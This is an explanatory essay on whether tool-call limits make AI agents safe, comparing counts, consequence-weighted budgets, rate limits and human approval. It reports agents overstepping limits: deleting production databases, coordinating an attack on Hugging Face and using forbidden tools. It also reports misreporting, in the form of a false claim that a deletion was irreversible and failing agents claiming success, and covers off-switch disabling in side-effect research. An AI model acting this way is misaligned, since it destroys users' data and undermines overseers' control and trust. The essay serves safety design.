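The formula assumes that every agent has the same rate of irreversible calls. Suppose instead that 4% of agents write to customers and a fifth of their calls are irreversible, while the other 96% never do anything irreversible. If all the agents make the same number of calls, the average rate is still 0.8%. The table gives the share of runs with at least one irreversible action.

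| Calls per run | Every agent at 0.8% | 4% of agents at 20%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 55% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 4.0% |

In the last column, cutting the limit from 1,000 calls to 10 hardly changes how many runs include an irreversible action. But it reduces the number of irreversible actions by each agent that writes to customers from about 200 per run to 2. The lower limit is therefore useful if harm grows with each message, but not if the first message does the damage.

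The timing of an irreversible action also matters. A coding agent might read and edit for 40 calls and then release its work to customers with the 41st. A limit of 40 calls would prevent the release, which was the purpose of the run, but one more call would allow it. Another agent might delete the old version of a program before building the new one. If a limit stops the run between those steps, the user has neither version.

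Agents are also more likely to make mistakes in some situations than in others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how often agents make changes that the user hasn't authorized. It had 11 models attempt 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with a cap of 16 steps per run. One task was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread contained two emails from her with that subject. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but many picked one of the emails and sent it.

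Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the others. Among ambiguous tasks, it ranged from 10.6% when the item stood alone to 76.1% when the item belonged to a structure such as a thread or a recurring series. The overall rate also varied by model, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The cap was the same in every run, so it can't explain these differences.

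The researchers built traps into the tasks, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. An unauthorized change may be reversible, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm a change would do. In about half of the runs with a violation, the change was visible to people outside the workspace.

### When one call deletes a database

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that, according to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Customers lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

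Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains why one call could do so much damage. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix this with an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited function but that gave broad permissions. Railway required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. The most recent restore point was months old.

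When the company questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the reply, which lists checks the agent hadn't made, such as reading Railway's documentation on storage volumes. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behavior, and most of the public facts come from Crane. But the checks would have taken extra calls, so a careful run would have taken more actions and changed much less.

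According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. At about 466 files a second, the agent could not have made a separate tool call for each file, so a small number of commands almost certainly deleted them.

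These cases show how much one call can change, but not how often agents destroy data, because uneventful runs don't make the news. If no single call can change more than c, a run of n calls can change at most n × c. For an agent whose only tool deletes one named file at a time, c is one file. If the agent can run any command, c is everything its permissions cover. At PocketOS, c included the whole database and its backups, so even a limit of one call would not have prevented the loss.

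### Whether anyone can undo it

The effect of a deletion also depends on what the agent leaves intact elsewhere. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

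The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and a university blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that Replit recovered the data. PocketOS couldn't fully recover its last few months of records. Both agents deleted a live database, but the lasting damage was very different because the companies had different backups available.

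Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must have the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Sending an email to a customer fails the third condition once the customer reads it, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

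An action can become harder to undo after the run has ended. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring an earlier copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. Software that merged the changes preserved both when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone else to resolve.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to agents. Their draft ratings put 62.1% in the lowest of five classes, which includes read-only tools, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two undecided. Of the other 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. This wasn't an independent check, but it suggests that a figure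 such as Claude's 0.8% could depend heavily on how "irreversible" is defined.

More than a fifth of the tools were in the highest class, while fewer than one in a hundred of Anthropic's calls appeared irreversible. The samples and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but agents that can do a lot of damage yet mostly use harmless tools would produce this kind of gap. Their usual calls would be a poor guide to the worst call they could make.

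### Totals across many agents

A limit on each run doesn't restrict the number of runs, even if an agent shares its budget with its subagents. Ten agents limited to 100 calls each can make 1,000 calls in total. If they make all 1,000, and each call has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, each agent has a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is over 99.9%.

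METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that they weren't supposed to have. That is an average of about 58 per agent. A limit of 100 messages for each agent would have allowed up to 120,000, far above the actual total, and a limit of 50 would still have allowed 60,000. (If a few agents posted most of the messages, a limit would have reduced the total by more.)

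Agents working together can also have a larger effect than the sum of what each does alone. A message to another agent changes almost nothing outside the board, but it can give a thousand agents something one of them learned. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. A harness that counted each agent's calls separately would have recorded many runs of modest length and no total for the group.

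### Relative reachability

If a count can't measure footprint, a better measure has to depend on the changes themselves. Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for one that doesn't require a list of every possible kind of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

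reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how much the current state differs from the baseline, and β sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the task. With a suitable β, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task is worth more than the penalty, but it will walk around a vase on its shortest route.

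One simple choice of d depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred, because the agent can't return in either case. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every possible state s:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability the agent can have of ever reaching s from x.

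With three vases, each either intact or broken, there are eight possible states. An agent that starts with all three intact can reach any of them. Once it has broken one vase, it can never reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so d is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, seven states are out of reach and d is 0.875. In general, breaking k vases gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. By this measure, breaking a hundred vases is less than twice as bad as breaking one, because every combination of broken and intact vases has equal weight.

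The number of actions doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that walks around the room for a thousand steps without touching the vases gets no penalty, since it can still reach every state. Breaking all three costs 0.875 whether the agent topples the shelf with one push or breaks the vases one at a time. This remains true when the researchers use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The three separate breakages then cost 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which again add up to 0.875. (In another version, R also falls with the number of steps needed to reach a state, so ordinary movement can cost a little.)

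An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues shows that pressure to use fewer steps can make side effects worse. An agent in a small grid has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer path pushes it to one side, and the agent can move it back later. The agent received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each step. Without a penalty for side effects, it learned the shortest path. With the relative reachability penalty, it learned the longer one.

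Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against that baseline, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure a change by its effect on what the agent could achieve afterwards. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them:

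penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The researchers divide the penalty by the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, multiply the result by a constant λ, and subtract that from the task reward.

Suppose an agent at a car rental company has three auxiliary goals: confirming bookings, sending invoices and keeping the website running. It could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Looking up one booking leaves all three scores at 10, so the penalty is zero. Deleting the database reduces the first two to zero, a total change of 20, which is divided by the do-nothing total of 30 to give a penalty of 0.67. Obtaining an administrator's password might raise the third score from 10 to 30. The penalty would again be 0.67, because the formula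 counts gains as well as losses.

Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because they want people to be able to correct the agent. An agent can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown improves its prospects on almost all of them. If only losses counted, the agent would not be penalized for avoiding shutdown. In the researchers' test on a grid with an off-switch, an agent using the original version of relative reachability disabled the switch, and one using their full method did not. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people want.

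The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers care about. In the crate test, similar to the box experiment, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to pursue different goals usually go together, so damaging the environment reduces most of them at once.

Each of the five test grids ended after at most 20 steps. The full method avoided the side effect in every grid, while an ordinary agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled the off-switch within the same limit.

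The off-switch also shows why it is hard to assign consequences to single steps. The agent has two chances to disable the switch before it shuts down. If it does nothing on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second, so comparing only the next step makes the first chance look unimportant. With the paper's default settings, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparing staying on with shutting down gives 250. To catch the difference, the researchers had to compare what would happen over several steps if the agent did nothing further.

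Operators can't yet use either measure to track how much a software agent changes. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, and a desktop with 400 files, each either present or deleted, already has 2⁴⁰⁰ states. Attainable utility preservation needs only estimates for a list of goals, which should be easier to scale, but Turner and colleagues tested it only in small grids. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during testing, for instance by having a second language model imitate the tools so that no real system is at risk.

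## What should a limit count if its purpose is safety?

A limit works by stopping an agent, and stopping can do damage. An agent often has to make changes that only make sense together, such as taking money out of one account and putting it into another. If a limit stops the agent partway through, the result can be worse than if the agent had never started.

### Stopping halfway through a migration

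Suppose a car rental company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The company's website reads from the old database until someone switches it to the new one. The agent makes two calls to look at the databases, then moves the records in ten batches of 1,000. For each batch, it copies the records, checks the copy and deletes the originals. Then it switches the website to the new database and tests it. The job takes 34 tool calls.

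With a limit of 25 calls, the agent finishes seven batches, copies and checks the eighth, and stops. The website still uses the old database, so 7,000 customers can't log in, even though the agent made no mistake in any step.

The agent could have done the same work in a different order, copying all ten batches, checking them, switching and testing the website, and only then deleting the originals. That also takes 34 calls. The table shows how many customers the website can't find if the run stops at the limit.

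| Tool-call limit | Deleting each batch after copying it | Deleting everything at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 7,000 | 0 |
| 32 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 |

The most harmful limit is 32, just two calls short of what the job needs. If the agent deletes the originals last, it can stop at any point and the website still works. (A real migration would also have to handle records that customers change during the copying.)

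An operator can reserve part of the allowance for cleanup, in case the agent doesn't choose the safer order. Anthropic tells programmers to allow one turn for the closing message, but cleanup takes more. In the migration, a warning after call 17 would leave eight calls, enough to copy the five deleted batches back to the old database and check them. A warning after call 23 would leave only two calls to restore seven batches. The harness should decide when to warn the agent, because the models Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated how much work remained.

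The agent should also save a record of its progress, such as a list of finished batches, somewhere that survives the run. An agent in a resumed session keeps its earlier context, but that context doesn't include changes other people have made since. The agent needs to check the databases before it continues, because an engineer may have restored some of the missing records by hand.

Only some steps are safe to repeat. Suppose a new agent takes over the migration and copies the eighth batch again. If its command adds records, the new database ends up with 1,000 duplicates. If the command stores each record under the customer's number and replaces any record already there, the second copy changes nothing. Programmers call such a step idempotent. A payment can also be idempotent if it carries a unique reference number and the bank ignores a second request with the same number.

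Databases also let a programmer group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If a limit stops an agent partway through a transaction, the data stays as it was. Transactions are harder to arrange across two separate databases, and they cannot undo the sending of an email.

For such cases, OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts. In its example, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when someone shuts it down. A script prepared in advance would tell the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. The script runs without the agent, so it uses none of the agent's turns. OpenAI acknowledges that fallbacks get harder to maintain as tasks become more complex, and that some might require a second agent.

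A limit on tool calls can take effect partway through a single response. Agno's framework for building agents lets programmers set such a limit, and if an agent requests more calls at once than it has left, the framework carries out only as many as the limit allows. If an agent with one call left requested a withdrawal from one account and a deposit into another, the withdrawal would go through but the money would never reach the second account. Refusing the whole group of calls would be safer.

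Even when a stop does no damage, the operator may not find out what the agent did. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes agents that reach their turn limit, mostly while using tools. Some of the work seems to be finished, but the developer can't retrieve the final output or the last tool result. Catching the error and trying one more round of tool calls produced the same error. The developer has lost some money if the agent was only reading, but if it was also writing, the developer doesn't know which changes it made. A log that the harness updates after every call would record the changes however the run ended.

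### One total, or a limit for each tool

The simplest design is one limit on activity over the whole run, which a group of agents can share. Docker makes all subagents draw on the same budget because otherwise a run could multiply its allowance by starting more of them. Docker's limit doesn't cap total activity across sessions, however, because a user gets a new budget with each new session.

A single total treats all calls alike, which is its main weakness. Agno recommends its tool-call limit for preventing loops and controlling cost and performance, but doesn't list safety as a reason.

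With separate limits for each tool, an operator could let a support agent read as many bookings as it needs, send five emails and pay one refund. LangChain's tool-call limit can apply to a single tool. Docker similarly offers named budgets that several agents can share. In its example, two agents share a three-cent budget for command-line work, and one of them also has a time budget for research.

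An agent that reaches its limit on one tool may be able to get the same result another way. If it has used up its five emails, it might send a sixth with a shell command. OpenAI's white paper describes a less direct workaround, in which an agent that is not allowed to take an action emails a person and persuades them to take it. Limits per tool therefore work best when each tool does one narrow thing and the agent has no general-purpose tool. An agent that operates a whole computer through its screen has essentially one tool, so limits per tool can't separate one kind of action from another.

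A single permitted call can also have a large effect. An email can go to one customer or to the whole mailing list, and a refund can be $50 or $5,000.

### A budget that charges by consequence

An operator could score each action by the harm it might do, rather than counting calls, and stop the agent when its total score reaches a limit. Suppose the car rental company scores its support agent's actions in points, with each point standing for $10 of possible harm.

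| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Reading a booking | 0 |
| Changing a booking, if the software can restore the old version | 1 |
| Emailing a customer | 5 per recipient |
| Paying a refund | 1 per $10 |
| Deleting records that have no backup | A person must approve |

Each run has a budget of 40 points. On a normal run, the agent reads 60 bookings, changes 12, emails three customers and pays a refund of $100. That uses 12 + 15 + 10 = 37 points and 76 tool calls. The table compares this run with three that go wrong, under the points budget and under a plain limit of 80 tool calls.

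| Run | Tool calls | Points | Limit of 80 calls | Budget of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 76 | 37 | Finishes | Finishes |
| Mistaken email to 200 customers, one call each | 201 | 1,000 | Stops after 79 emails | Stops after 8 emails |
| The same email, sent with one call | 2 | 1,000 | Finishes | Software refuses the email |
| Refund of $5,000 instead of $50 | 2 | 500 | Finishes | Software refuses the refund |

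A limit on tool calls cannot separate these runs, because any limit high enough for the normal run also lets an agent make the two calls that email everyone or pay out $5,000. Under the points budget, the software can refuse both calls because it calculates how many points each one uses before carrying it out.

The guarantee has a simple form. If the agent takes actions 1 to n, and action i has price wᵢ and can do at most hᵢ of harm in the same units, then

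h₁ + … + hₙ ≤ w₁ + … + wₙ ≤ B

where B is the budget. The second inequality always holds because the software enforces it, but the first requires that no action do more harm than its price. Here, one run could then do at most $400 of harm. A plain limit on tool calls is the special case in which every price is 1.

Setting correct prices is the hard part. An email that contains another customer's medical details could do far more than $50 of harm. When Sufi reviewed draft ratings of how hard tools' effects are to undo, almost half moved up, so an operator who prices actions quickly will probably set many prices too low. A tool that can run any command is even harder to price. A cautious operator would have to price it by the most damaging command the agent's permissions allow, and the agent could then rarely use it without exceeding its limit.

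Reading uses no points in this example because an agent that knew its budget could otherwise save points by checking less. If reading each booking used a point, the normal run would use 97 points. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database skipped checks that would have been mostly reading. Some reading should use points, such as opening medical records or fetching web pages from outside the company. An operator can still add an ordinary limit on turns or cost to stop an agent that reads forever.

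Products already sort actions by consequence, though usually to decide on permissions. Anthropic's software runs read-only tools in parallel but runs tools one at a time if they can change something. It assumes a programmer's own tools can change something unless the programmer marks them read-only, which is a sensible default for assigning points too. The software also lets programmers add hooks, which are code that runs before each tool call and can reject it, and a hook could add up points. When the software rejects a call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't proceed, so the point values have to cover other routes to the same result.

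When an agent handles money, a limit can count the money directly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorization that caps total bank transfers at base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent checks every action against the authorization and blocks any it doesn't allow. The cap can't ensure that the agent pays the right people, so the authorization also restricts which employee records the agent can use.

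### Limits on speed

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given period. If an agent can do at most r units of harm per hour and someone stops it within T hours of its first mistake, the total harm is at most r × T. For example, an agent limited to ten emails an hour can send at most 30 bad ones if someone stops it within three hours. If nobody is watching, it can send 1,680 in a week.

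IMDA warns that agents act so quickly that people may not be able to stop unauthorized actions in time. Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A limit of ten files a minute would have stretched the deletion to 80 hours, enough time for the user to notice. The limit would have had to count files rather than commands, and no rate limit would have stopped the single call at PocketOS.

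IMDA recommends rate limits to prevent excessive tool use, while OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends them to stop one user from flooding an AI service with requests. An operator who copies a limit like OWASP's from a security checklist may restrict how often people can send the agent requests, but not what the agent can do.

### Asking a person

An operator can also require a person's approval after a set number of consequential actions, so that the agent never makes more than, say, ten changes between reviews. This works only for changes that someone can undo. A person has to approve any irreversible action before it happens. OpenAI's white paper similarly recommends that actions people review only afterwards be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

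The number of approval requests depends heavily on what triggers them. Writes were 22% of the calls in Waghmare and Sufi's ordinary runs, so requiring approval for every write would produce about 220 requests per 1,000 calls. Requiring it only for irreversible actions would produce about eight, if those actions are as rare as Anthropic's data suggest. A person who can think about each of eight requests will probably start approving them without thinking when there are 220. IMDA advises organizations to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate or very quick responses may mean that they are approving without looking.

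Dayos, a company that automates business software, requires approval selectively for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to customers.

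Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking, but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent, which creates a risk. In Tencent's example, a developer approves a command that downloads a page of documentation, and the agent later requests a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can prompt the developer again, but only if its monitoring flags the command as suspicious.

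### Extensions and failures

Extensions let an operator start with a tight limit and raise it when a run needs more. Gao and Peng found that one-time extensions saved money, but those were automatic, which amounts to setting a higher limit in two stages. For safety, someone has to decide whether to grant the extension. Docker's software offers the user the option to continue when an agent reaches its maximum number of iterations, but when the agent reaches its budget, the run ends and the user has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. Editing the configuration is slower, which makes it harder to approve an extension out of habit.

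Each extension limits how much an agent does before the next decision, but the person granting extensions determines the total. That person may have little information beyond the agent's own account. In Zeng and colleagues' work, failing agents often reported success, and most of the models that Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success late in runs that failed. The person deciding should therefore see evidence from outside the model, such as test results and a list of the changes so far.

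Counting failures gives the operator another signal. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that automates security questionnaires, uses software that scores each draft answer, sends it back for revision, and ends the run if the answer doesn't pass within three iterations. That limit is meant to improve accuracy, but a similar one could count refused permissions and errors from outside systems. The PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to get around a credentials problem, and agents in PropensityBench used the forbidden tool in tests where the safe one always failed.

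IMDA recommends alerts for attempted unauthorized access and repeated failed tool calls. A hard limit on such failures might not work well, because an agent may do something dangerous after only one. The limit also shouldn't count failing tests, since coding agents see many of those in normal work.

### The case for a plain count

A plain limit on turns or tool calls has advantages over these more elaborate designs. The harness needs only a counter, which works the same whether the agent is confused, mistaken or deceptive. The operator also doesn't have to foresee which actions are dangerous, whereas limits that weight actions by risk don't protect against harms nobody anticipated. OpenAI's white paper also gives a reason to keep runs short, which is that rare errors accumulate. If each action is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, an agent gets 100 actions in a row right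 only 37% of the time.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper, proposes regulating agents by how long a sequence of actions they take on their own, because of the existential risk they may pose to humanity's survival. It argues that a few actions combined may carry low risk because they aren't much different from isolated actions. Nobody can be certain of this for thousands or millions of optimized actions, so the paper concludes that regulators must prohibit such sequences. It recommends counting actions rather than measuring their effects because actions are easy to observe, while states of the world are hard to define or observe. This is a serious objection to measures such as relative reachability, which need to compare states.

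The proposal also assumes that developers know in advance which actions an agent can take. They do for an agent with four buttons, and the ceiling of 4ⁿ on how much it can raise the chance of a disaster supports the argument mathematically. But the assumption fails for an agent that writes its own commands, because a single action can be a script with a million operations. The rule would also stop harmless agents, such as one that checks a system every minute.

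The most practical argument against relying on a plain count is that operators have to set it high enough for useful work. A support agent that normally needs 76 calls can easily make a harmful one without reaching its limit. If the operator lowers the limit until the agent has almost no room for harm, the agent can't do its job and is more likely to stop partway through a task. A low limit can also give an operator false reassurance, leading them to leave broad permissions in place because the agent has only twenty calls. Whatever a limit counts, it helps only if the agent can't change it or restart itself to get a new one.

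### What official and industry guidance recommends

OpenAI's 2023 white paper made an early recommendation close to a time limit. To prevent accidents when agents run for a long time without supervision, it suggested that deployers make agents "periodically 'time out' until a human reviews and reauthorizes them." It gave no interval. It also said that the benefit has to be weighed against the loss of usefulness, and that hard-coded restrictions may work less well as agents get better at evading them. It said users should also be able to shut down any subagents an agent had started.

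OWASP's list of risks for 2025 contains the most direct recommendation to count actions, telling developers to "implement restrictions on the number of queued actions and total actions." The restriction is meant to keep a service working under heavy load and prevent huge bills, not to limit what an agent might do to a customer's data. For the same item, Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends blocking "recursive or runaway agents" and requiring manual approval for high-cost actions.

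Singapore's government has written more specifically about agents. In January 2026, its digital ministry launched a voluntary framework for organizations that deploy them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. The framework's section on limits names three things to restrict, none of which is the number of steps: the tools and systems an agent can reach, its autonomy, and its area of impact. It suggests restricting autonomy with fixed procedures that the agent has to follow, and impact with isolated environments and ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

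IMDA's general rule is to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits, and bound by design." For instance, if an agent shouldn't use a tool, the software should block the tool, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. A turn limit in the harness is also deterministic, but that doesn't make it a restriction on impact.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the result would be. It lists the number of steps a task needs under likelihood, because complex tasks are less predictable. Under severity, it lists whether the agent's actions can be reversed, whether it has access to sensitive data, and whether it can write or only read. On this view, a step limit might make errors less likely, but an operator who wants to make them less severe has to change the agent's permissions.

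In June, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released further guidance, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), for public consultation. IMDA's framework refers organizations to a draft of this guidance for a fuller list of controls.

IMDA also advises that the software refuse an action by default if the person responsible for approval is unreachable, or if the action is of a new kind that no approval policy covers.
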